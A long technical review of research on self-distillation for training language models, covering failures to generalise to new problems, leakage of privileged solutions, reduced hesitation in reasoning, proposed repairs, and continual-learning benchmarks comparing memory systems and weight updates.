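The retest also covered On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method for maths in which the self-teacher sees a reference solution. In the published version, the self-teacher also runs in reasoning mode, while the student answers directly. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning mode, averaged 19.3% on three competitions before training and 33.1% after. It reached 33.2% when the self-teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when the self-teacher saw no solution. When the self-teacher didn't use reasoning mode, training with the correct solution raised the score only to 19.5%. The student had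 learned to reason at length, and the solutions had contributed nothing.

### Which way the update points

Adhinarta and colleagues also looked for the cause in the updates themselves. An update $g$ is a direction in the space of all the model's weights. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ in that direction, its expected reward $J$ on new problems changes by about

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla_\theta J(\theta), g \rangle.$$

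The reward rises if $g$ points at least partly the same way as the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, and falls if it points partly the other way. The cosine similarity measures this agreement and is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Adhinarta and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. They prove that learning from an ideal self-teacher, which makes every passing answer more likely by the same factor, moves the weights in exactly the direction that raises expected reward. A real self-teacher that has just read one solution may instead favour answers that resemble it.

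They computed each method's update on the training problems, without applying it, and compared it with GRPO's update on the held-out problems.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's updates agreed less with the held-out direction than GRPO's did on every model, and on Qwen3-8B they pointed away from it. They were also nearly identical from run to run, while GRPO's varied a great deal. This is consistent with the purpose of grading every token, which was to remove the noise of a single score. SDPO removed most of that noise, but its updates often did not point in a direction that helped with new problems.

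But the measurement explains only part of the results. On Olmo-3-7B, SDPO's update pointed slightly in the right direction, yet accuracy on new problems fell by 9.9 points, the largest drop. The comparison describes small steps from the untrained model, and the effect of 200 steps can be quite different. On Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether SDPO's update helps or harms.

If the self-teacher's signal is precise but biased and the reward is noisy but right on average, it makes sense to use both. *I-SDPO* relies on the reward when a group contains both passing and failing answers, and it averaged 70.3% on the science questions, higher than SDPO or GRPO alone. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) adds self-distillation to reward-based training, with a weight that declines over time, and beat GRPO on all of its benchmarks. Adhinarta and colleagues deliberately left such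 combinations out of their study, so their results aren't evidence against combining the two signals.

### Which original findings remain

Adhinarta and colleagues didn't rerun the experiments on model size, kinds of feedback or token-level credit. Those measurements still stand, but the coding experiments all tested models on the same problems they trained on, so they only show what helps a model master those problems. We don't yet know whether error messages or token-level credit also help with new problems, and the bigger lead for larger models could be partly because larger models overfit faster.

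The result on single hard problems is more secure, because the model only had to solve the problem it was practising and didn't have to carry anything over to others. The retest didn't repeat this test, and the conclusion that SDPO can learn before the first success is unaffected. A company could use SDPO this way to find one working program and then discard the altered model.

A search found no reply to the retest from Hübotter and colleagues. In his slides of April 2026, six months earlier, Hübotter had listed performance and avoiding forgetting among the goals that self-distillation already met, and had put a question mark only beside learning from few samples. He asked whether updating a model's weights could ever teach it from as few examples as putting the same information in its context. The comparison on the hard coding problems gives an early answer for one narrow case. SDPO found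 solutions more often than feedback in context did, but it typically needed hundreds of attempts.

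## Why self-distillation can teach the wrong thing

In SDPO and OPSD, the self-teacher gets information that the model won't have when deployed, such as an error message or a correct solution. Researchers call this privileged information. Some of what the self-teacher prefers is good practice that the student can adopt. The rest follows only from the privileged information, so the student can't learn it as a skill.

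Suppose half the shops that want a migration keep their records in New York time and half in UTC, and the task description doesn't specify which. A self-teacher whose prompt includes "these records are in New York time" gives New York a probability of 1. Without that sentence, the student has at most a 0.5 chance of choosing correctly unless it opens a receipt to check. The self-teacher doesn't need to check, so it gives opening a receipt a low probability, and training the student to imitate it makes the student less likely to check.

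Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the loss in this kind of training has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}).$$

Here $X$ is the task, $Y_t$ is the next token and $R$ is the privileged information. The first part measures how far the student's prediction is from the average prediction of self-teachers with different information, which is 50–50 in the example. Training can reduce this part to zero. The second part is the information that $R$ gives about the next token, which is one bit in the example. A student without access to $R$ can't remove this part and can only memorise which time zone went with each training task, which doesn't help with a new shop.

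This doesn't prove that training must go wrong. Over many shops, the pushes towards New York and towards UTC cancel, and ordinary next-token prediction also has some loss that no model can remove. Yang and colleagues argue that the pushes may not cancel in practice, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, but only experiments can show how much harm this does.

### Citing a solution that isn't there

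Yang and colleagues used OPSD to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. In one answer, the trained model calculated a result and then wrote that "the reference solution says" something different, although it had been given only the question. This behavior, called leakage, became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

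The gap between student and self-teacher shrank briefly and then stayed close to its starting level, as the theorem predicts. With a separate, larger teacher that saw only the question, the gap kept shrinking. Passing on less of the self-teacher's prediction didn't solve the problem, and leakage was worst when the student learned only the self-teacher's most likely token.

A developer can easily search for phrases such as "the reference solution", but there is no similar phrase to search for when an agent has learned to assume New York time.

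### A teacher with no reason to hesitate

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" before they check a step or try another approach. Kim and colleagues varied one model's input and counted how often ten such words appeared in its answers to 100 maths problems.

| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
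| Also a short solution, without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Also a full solution, with the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain only part of the drop, since doubt words also fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, its score on the 2024 AIME changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. The score fell to 20.2% when they instead used 800 correct answers written after seeing a solution. Since both sets contained only correct answers, the damage came from how they were written. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), by several of the same researchers, found a similar fall, from 50% to 30%, after fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning with the expressions of doubt removed.

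Kim and colleagues also tested directly whether expressing less doubt lowers accuracy. They ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. Expressing less doubt therefore seems to be one cause of SDPO's drop in accuracy, but probably not the only one.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five reasoning models with OPSD, and all five got worse on three maths competitions, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points. They also ran the most useful control, training the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, both with and without the solutions. The average score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% without them, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher was given the solutions. The student, tasks and length of training were the same in both runs,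 so giving the teacher the solutions caused the drop.

In one answer that ended correctly, the student wrote "but" before reconsidering a step. The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did, so training would strongly discourage it. After training with this teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 3.9. The changes were smaller across the five OPSD models, where words for checking fell by 17% and words for backtracking fell by 2%. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't shown that these changes are the main cause of the lower scores.

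The harm depends on how many tokens the model can use per answer. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the OPSD models did about as well as before or better, and fell behind only with longer limits. The harm also depends on whether the model reasons at length during training. Qwen3-4B kept its average score when it was trained with its reasoning mode off and tested with it on. When reasoning was on during training, a related method tested in *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) lowered the same model's score by 8 to 11 points on each competition.

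This helps explain why SDPO does well in chemistry and badly in maths. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions come from only six main types, so a model can learn each routine and stop second-guessing it. In maths, they trained Qwen3-8B on sets of between 1 and 512 problems and on a full set of about 14,000. Training on more problems reduced the damage on new ones, but even with the full set, the model scored lower after SDPO than before it. So a shortage of training problems doesn't fully explain SDPO's poor results on new maths problems.

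### Credit that misses the mistake

Self-distillation also relies on the self-teacher's probabilities changing where the mistake is, such as at the third step of the shop's migration. Maniparambil and colleagues checked this on wrong answers in which two other models had agreed on the location of the errors. They compared how much the self-teacher's predictions shifted just after the first error with how much they shifted after sound sentences in the same answer. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for Qwen3-1.7B, where zero means that the predictions shifted no more after the error than after sound sentences.

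| What the self-teacher saw | Logic puzzles | Hard maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| A critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |

When the self-teacher had only the solution, its signal barely changed at the errors. Averaged over a whole answer, the signal didn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones to the same problem, which a pass-or-fail score does perfectly.

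The critics had seen the same solution, so the difference didn't come from extra information. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution step by step, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while only computing probabilities for existing text. Critiques also restored the self-teacher's hesitation after errors. In the logic puzzles, words such as "Wait" became the most likely next token at 24% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 5% when the self-teacher had only the solution.

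These tests used solutions rather than the compiler messages that SDPO uses. A message that names the faulty line removes the need to search for the error, so it may well lead to better credit assignment.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), an audit from Meta, reached a similar conclusion using a different test. It used maths problems that Qwen3 models had failed in all 12 attempts. When shown the solution, the models solved 41% to 64% of them, up from at most 3%, though fewer than half of the improved answers gave a complete argument of their own. But when shown part of an answer that already contained an error, the same models noticed the error only 13% to 26% of the time, so finishing a problem correctly is evidently a different skill from finding someone else's mistake.

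The audit also tested whether the solutions caused OPSD's gains. The largest gains came when the self-teacher used its reasoning mode and the student answered directly. After 100 steps, students whose self-teacher was not given the solution scored higher than students whose self-teacher was, by 15 points at 4 billion weights and 9 points at 8 billion. At 1.7 billion, the difference was too small to be sure of. The October 2026 retest of SDPO and OPSD had found the same pattern. A rise in accuracy after OPSD is therefore not by itself evidence that the model learned from the solutions.

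### What to show the self-teacher

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the maths side of this research and propose a test taken from robotics, which is that privileged information is safe if the student could work it out from the information it will have in use. For example, a driving program that has an exact map of the road can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera picture also shows where the road goes. They use this test to rank kinds of information from riskiest to safest, roughly as below. The second column gives the shop's version of each.

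| What the self-teacher sees | For the shop | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The right monthly totals | Little effect in self-distillation, harmful when a strong model taught a weaker one |
| Full solution | A complete, correct migration | Up to 17% lower accuracy in reasoning models |
| Plan or hints | "Settle the time zone before importing" | Helpful when a strong model taught a weaker one |
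| Criteria for a good answer | "Each sale belongs to its local month" | More varied answers, little gain in accuracy |
| Critique or error report | "January includes sales from February" | Better than the solution in maths, better than GRPO in code |

The top of the review's ranking fits the evidence poorly. For self-distillation, the full solution belongs there, because Kaur and colleagues found that showing it did more damage than showing only the final answer, as the review reports. The worst result for final answers comes from a strong model teaching a weaker one, where final answers lowered a score from 63.0% to 59.5% while hints raised it to 71.3%.

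Feedback on failures is likely to be safer than answers, because it concerns what the student did and reveals less of what a perfect attempt would contain. An agent can also often get the same feedback when it is in use, by running its program or comparing one month's total with the receipts. In one maths comparison that the review cites, a critique that rewrote only the wrong steps beat the full solution by 5.3 points.

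But the review's evidence for error messages is that SDPO beat GRPO in code, and Kim and colleagues had already pointed out in March 2026 that this lead came from problems the model had practised. SDPO's failure on new problems isn't clear evidence against error messages either, because its self-teacher also received successful answers whenever they were available. Feedback on failures is probably safer than answers, but nobody has compared all these kinds of information in self-distillation using the same models and new problems.

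Feedback can also leak the answer, as in "you should have used New York time." Feedback such as "January includes sales from February" instead points to a problem the model can check for itself.

### Repairs

The repair in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, called RLSD, lets the reward decide whether to encourage or discourage an attempt, and uses the self-teacher only to set the size of each token's update. If $A$ is the attempt's advantage in GRPO, and $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the self-teacher and student give a token, the token's advantage is

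$$\hat{A}_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T}{P_S}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)},$$

where "clip" keeps $w_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25 and the self-teacher thinks a token ten times less likely than the student does, the token gets −0.275. A token that the self-teacher thinks ten times likelier gets −0.225.

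The self-teacher can't reverse an update, which limits what can leak. But its adjustments are small, and after step 50 RLSD is the same as GRPO, so its 2.3-point lead at step 200 is surprisingly large. RLSD also loses self-distillation's main advantage on hard tasks, because when every attempt fails, $A$ is zero and the self-teacher has nothing to adjust.

*MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) keeps imitation but masks different passages of the solution at random. It averages the self-teacher's predictions over several masked versions and follows the average less closely where the predictions disagree too much for it to be reliable. This approximates the average over many solutions that a student could learn. The frequency of hesitation words dipped slightly and then recovered, while under OPSD it kept falling.

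(In these experiments, ordinary OPSD improved the same Qwen3 models that it harmed in the experiments by Kaur and colleagues. The moment of measurement may matter, because Liu and colleagues also saw OPSD peak early and then decline.)

Other repairs change the self-teacher's prediction before the student copies it. *DemoPSD* moves the target back towards the student's own prediction wherever the two disagree strongly, treating strong disagreement as a sign of leakage. But it can also mean that the student made a mistake. The self-teacher should disagree most with the shop's agent at the step where the agent assumed UTC, and *DemoPSD* would weaken that correction too. Purified OPSD, which Qiu and Agarwal tested, tries to separate leakage from mistakes by discounting whatever a self-teacher would predict if given the solution but not the problem. *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues,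 2026) adjusts the self-teacher's internal activations to suppress mentions of the solution and encourage second thoughts, which returned both behaviours to the levels of the original model.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPD, a method that trains the self-teacher to read feedback. Teacher updates train the model, with the feedback in its context, to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. These alternate with student updates, which train the model without the feedback to imitate the teacher. One teacher update for every five student updates worked best, and training took 30% to 55% longer than with SDPO. VPD delayed the collapse that occurs with SDPO in maths, but GRPO still did better in maths and with models that had only been pre-trained.

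Finally, Maniparambil and colleagues had a model write critiques of failed attempts and showed them to the self-teacher, but only when another attempt at the same problem had passed. They applied the extra training signal only to the sentence that the critique quoted and the 50 tokens after it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 320 logic puzzles about four to eight people, and tested it on new puzzles, including some with nine to eleven people. Having the model write its own critiques added only 6% to the time per step, though the model needed the correct solution to write them.

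| Repair | Result | New test problems? |
|---|---|---|
| RLSD | 56.2%, against 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for OPSD, on five tests with images | Yes |
| MASS | 73.2%, against 69.0% for OPSD, on three maths competitions (Qwen3-8B) | Yes |
| DemoPSD | Above GRPO and SDPO on science questions | Yes, and also GPQA |
| Purified OPSD | 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model, where OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 below | Yes |
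| Steered self-teacher | Above OPSD on AIME and HMMT | Yes |
| VPD, code | 49.6%, against 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO | No, the same 131 problems as SDPO |
| VPD, science | 77.2%, against 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO (Qwen3-8B) | Probably, but of familiar types |
| Critique first | 60.6% with critiques by GPT-5-mini and 59.3% with its own, against 56.7% without critiques and 50.9% for GRPO | Yes, and larger puzzles |

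The result for Purified OPSD is the best evidence that solutions can teach something. The student and self-teacher both used reasoning mode, so without the solution their predictions would have been identical and training would not have changed the student. In the critique experiment, the gain appeared only on the larger puzzles. On new puzzles of the size used in training, adding critiques raised or lowered accuracy by about a point.

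Most of these repairs need a successful attempt or a known answer. Maniparambil and colleagues also tested critiques based on verified solutions on four 16-person puzzles, each of which a model had failed 64 times. With GRPO alone, the model solved one by chance. With critiques, it solved two of the other three in a single run of 30 steps.

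## Learning across a series of tasks

Continual learning means improving over a series of tasks by using what earlier tasks revealed, without losing earlier abilities. For example, if a company's agent moves the records of ten shops into new systems, one after another, it should do the tenth migration better or faster because of the first nine. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) offers a simple test, which is to ask whether any of the first nine problems helped a model with the tenth.

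An agent with good recall can still fail this test. It might answer every question about the first shop's files, then assume UTC at the second. A strong model could also get all ten migrations right without learning anything from them, so high scores aren't enough to pass. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure continual learning because their problems are independent of one another. Solving one AIME problem, for example, probably won't help much with the next.

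### Six series with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of tasks. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover as it works but couldn't know from its training.

| Series | Length | What there is to discover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | All the transmitters, many of them silent in any one scan | Overlap between the reported and true occupied frequencies |
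| Bug fixing | 19 issues in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Share of 40 steps left over |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Obscure column names and inconsistent formats | Share of 15 exploratory queries left over |
| Patient survival | 20 data sets from five studies | Factors that affect survival in every study | Improvement over a simple average |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three kinds of opponent | Profit |
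| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects that stay the same | Accuracy of the forecast |

In the database series, prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else, much like the shop's unlabelled timestamps. A migration after question 20 changes some of the tables, so the system also has to notice which of its lessons are out of date.

To separate learning from starting ability, the researchers ran each system twice. In one run it kept whatever it had learned, and in the other they reset it before every task. If the average scores are $\bar r_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{reset}}$, and the highest possible score is $r_{\max}$, the gain is

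$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}.$$

In radio monitoring, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 out of 1 with its history and 0.22 without it, a gain of 38% of the available improvement. Every other model also scored about 0.22 without its history, because a single scan can't reveal a silent transmitter. This series therefore measures almost only what a system carries over.

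In some of the series, even an ideal learner could not achieve a gain of 100%. In the database series, for example, it would have to answer the first question correctly without looking at the database.

### Plain history against memory systems

The simplest system keeps the whole history of earlier tasks in the model's context. The others try to manage that history. One gives the model a notepad to update. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after each task. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex compress long conversations. None of these systems changes the model's weights.

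The table compares the average gains in the paper with those on the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

| Model | System | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
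| | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Plain history | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain history | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| | Plain history | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Elaborate memory systems gave no reliable advantage over plain history in series of 12 to 120 tasks. This is a safer conclusion than that of Asawa and colleagues, who say plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Plain history did have the highest gain in the paper, and the most expensive system, ACE, did badly. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain history in the paper and more on the leaderboard, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did better than plain history. Many of these differences are also within the margin of error, which is too small because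 the researchers ran each system only once with resets. Plain history should have more trouble with longer series, as it eventually stops fitting in the context.

Experience sometimes made a system worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) when the researchers reset it before every hand, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. In the patient series, hardly any system learned much.

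Agents often overreacted to the latest result. In the sales series, an agent received a score of 0.945, decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When the next score was 0.936, the agent decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It drew opposite lessons from nearly identical scores instead of using the several years of sales it had already seen.

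Another mistake was failing to use earlier findings. The fifteenth data set in the patient series didn't include family history or education, which one agent had seen in earlier studies. The agent needed its findings from those studies to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups of patients. Instead, it decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate.

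In a talk published by Snorkel AI, Asawa suggested that written notes may be harder to revise than plain history because the model has already become confident in them, but described this as intuition.

The leaderboard has no results for models newer than those in the paper, although other leaderboards on the same site include Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Newer models save time

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more recent models. In each series, an agent worked on three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, and had 30 minutes for each. It could submit as many solutions as it liked but had to choose one at the end. One version of the agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and the other started afresh each time.

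The table gives the fresh agent's final score out of 100 and how many points higher or lower the experienced agent scored. The last column compares the best solution found so far, averaged over the 30 minutes, so finding good solutions early improves an agent's result.

| Agent | Final score, fresh | Change in final score | Change in average over the 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
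| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience helped every agent find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better one. A quarter of the way to the deadline, the experienced agents led the fresh agents by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution faster. After that, the experienced agents improved no faster than the fresh ones.

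Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. In the energy forecasting series, they gave new agents written lessons from earlier problems in the same series, lessons from an unrelated series, or no lessons. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons raised the final score about as much as the relevant ones. In one failure, a very specific lesson led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of model.

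Saving time is still valuable. If an agent does its tenth migration in half an hour instead of two hours, the company pays a quarter as much. But these experiments are small, mostly with one pair of runs per comparison, and a series of five half-hour problems may be too short for much experience to build up. *ContinualSkillBench* uses 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped too, though by very different amounts.

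### Feedback from outside

Better feedback might help agents that draw false lessons on their own. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) compares feedback from a teacher with feedback that a model gives itself. After seeing one example, the model writes a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for a type of task. It can stop there, or it can try the task and revise the skill, either on its own or with a teacher's guidance. The teacher has a skill written by people and gives hints without revealing it.

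SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* reports that accuracy over 20 tasks was 10.2% without any skill and 74.5% with skills written by people.

| Model writing the skill | Written once | Revised alone | Revised with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 26.5% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.8% | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19.3% | 31.5% | 15.2% |
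| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7% | 27.7% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 38.0% | 17.8% |
| Average | 30.4% | 31.1% | 27.5% |

The benchmark's main finding is that outside feedback produces real gains, while self-feedback drifts after the first round. The round-by-round evidence comes from one model, Sonnet 4.6, on one category of tasks. Across all the tasks, teacher feedback worked better than self-feedback for four of the six models but worse on average, because two Gemini models did very badly with it. Sonnet 4.6 did best when it wrote the skill once and never revised it.

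Agents often ignored the skills, which was part of the problem. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro's teacher-guided skills only 41% of the time, compared with 75% for those it had revised alone. The skills also usually left out something essential to the task. They weren't too specific, since they worked about as well on new examples as on the one the model had seen.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also tests outside feedback, with newer models. Each of its 120 series has five professional assignments, such as reviewing, patching and documenting a computer chip's design, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Letting agents try again after telling them which category of requirements they had failed raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software. Opus 5 went from completing 42.2% of the assignments to 47.7%, and Sonnet 5 from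 27.0% to 40.2%. A second try without feedback would have produced some of this improvement. The benchmark also doesn't compare these agents with ones that were reset between tasks, so its scores don't measure how much the agents learned from earlier work.

If the tasks in a series have little in common, a good memory can't help, and every system performs about the same. AgentCL, another benchmark from June 2026, therefore builds series in coding, research and language reasoning where parts of earlier solutions are useful later, and compares them with series where this isn't guaranteed. Differences between memory designs were much clearer in the series designed for reuse. A weak result for a memory system may thus mean only that the earlier tasks contained little that could be reused.

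### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can also damage its earlier skills, because the training changes many of the weights those skills depend on. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it in neural networks since 1989.

Written lessons can have a similar effect if they are applied to every task. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.6 Flash on series that moved from one group of tasks to another. GEPA, which rewrites one shared prompt, improved most on the current group but lost an average of 4.3 points in stability, a measure of performance on the other groups. ReasoningBank, which retrieves a lesson only when a new task resembles the one it came from, lost 1.9 points but improved only about half as much on the current group.

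Keeping a separate note for each kind of task avoids some of this conflict. But all the model's skills share the same weights, so training has to protect old skills in some other way.

### Moving lessons into the weights

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which trains a model on demonstrations, meaning correct answers written by an expert. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the expert's text token by token. That text may be very different from anything the model would write, so the training has to change the model a lot.

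SDFT instead uses self-distillation, as SDPO does, but the self-teacher receives a demonstration rather than an error message. The student still trains on its own answers. The self-teacher is instructed to write its own answer, so it tends to keep the model's usual style while using what the demonstration shows. On a test of choosing software tools, the KL divergence between the self-teacher's predictions and the original model's was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

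The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on three skills in turn: using software tools, answering chemistry questions and clinical reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones.

They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The second column shows results on questions that depend on the new facts without mentioning them directly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

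| Method | Fully correct, direct questions | Correct, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Facts in the weights were therefore almost as useful as facts in the context, at least for one set of articles. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark for harder versions of this test. It measures, for example, whether a system updates outdated beliefs and combines new facts with old ones.

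SDFT used about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model seven points better. The student sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text, a form of the leakage that also affects OPSD.

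Some later results cast doubt on whether self-distillation prevents forgetting in general. In the October 2026 retest, training with SDPO on one science subject made the model much worse in other fields. SDFT might have done better, because it learns from an expert's answers instead of the model's own successes. But the retest shows that a model can forget a great deal while imitating its own better-informed predictions.

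The tests of forgetting in the SDFT experiments were also fairly easy. The six general benchmarks cover common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs, but not long mathematical reasoning, which self-distillation has harmed most. However, SDFT improved one reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%. Shenfeld and colleagues say that some forgetting remains, and they list learning from imperfect demonstrations or ordinary conversations as future work. The company with ten shops would need a demonstration of a correct migration before it could use SDFT.

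### How far behind people are models?

People seem to need far fewer examples than models do, but researchers disagree about the size of the gap. Patel discussed the question in a June 2026 essay on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from each example. A user of the online forum LessWrong argued in reply that much of the gap disappears once one counts prior learning.

The engineer who finds the time-zone mistake from one receipt has years of experience with clocks, shops and software, so she did not learn to do this from one example. But a model has also learned beforehand, from trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. If only text counts, including prior learning widens the gap between the amounts of data that people and models learn from. Prior experience is a more convincing explanation for the engineer's advantage if it includes everything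 people see, hear and do, and perhaps what they inherit through evolution, though there is no agreed way to convert these into tokens.

How much an already trained engineer or agent learns from the next few migrations matters more to a company with ten shops. Researchers could measure this with Continual Learning Bench by giving people the same 40 database questions. Snorkel AI is working on human scores for some of the tasks but hasn't published any, so we can't yet tell from a gain of 25% how far models are behind people.

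Reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed argue for agents that never stop learning, whereas today's models mostly learn in a separate training stage and then work with fixed weights. Asawa also expects learning in the weights to be the better approach in the long run, and compared today's models to "a super-intelligent three-year-old" that knows everything but can't learn anything new. In the Snorkel AI talk, Asawa said developers should start training from scratch, with a first stage that teaches a model how to learn. The model would then learn the rest while in use.

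This claim is too strong, since the same models learned the layout of an unfamiliar database within a few dozen questions. Starting again would also mean losing, at least at first, the ability to use new information in context. Models acquire this ability through pre-training, and plain history, written lessons and SDFT all rely on it.

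## Whether the gains reach long projects

Most of the tasks in these series took minutes or hours, but the information argument is about projects that last for weeks. Learning more from each attempt helps with such projects only if the extra lessons justify the resources a very long attempt requires.

### A rough cost model

Suppose a model needs $B$ bits of useful information to become good at some kind of work. If each episode takes $L$ tokens and provides $u$ useful bits, training takes

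$$T = \frac{B \times L}{u}$$

tokens. The table assumes that the model needs a million bits. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many bits broad competence takes. Except in the last row, an attempt takes a million tokens, which was Ord's guess for a task of an hour and a half.

| What the model learns from | Useful bits per episode | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 1 | $10^{12}$ |
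| A review with 100 useful bits | 100 | $10^{10}$ |
| The same review, with repetition and mistakes | 16 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| The same, with each lesson tested by a retry | 28 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| A review with 100 useful bits, 100-million-token project | 100 | $10^{12}$ |

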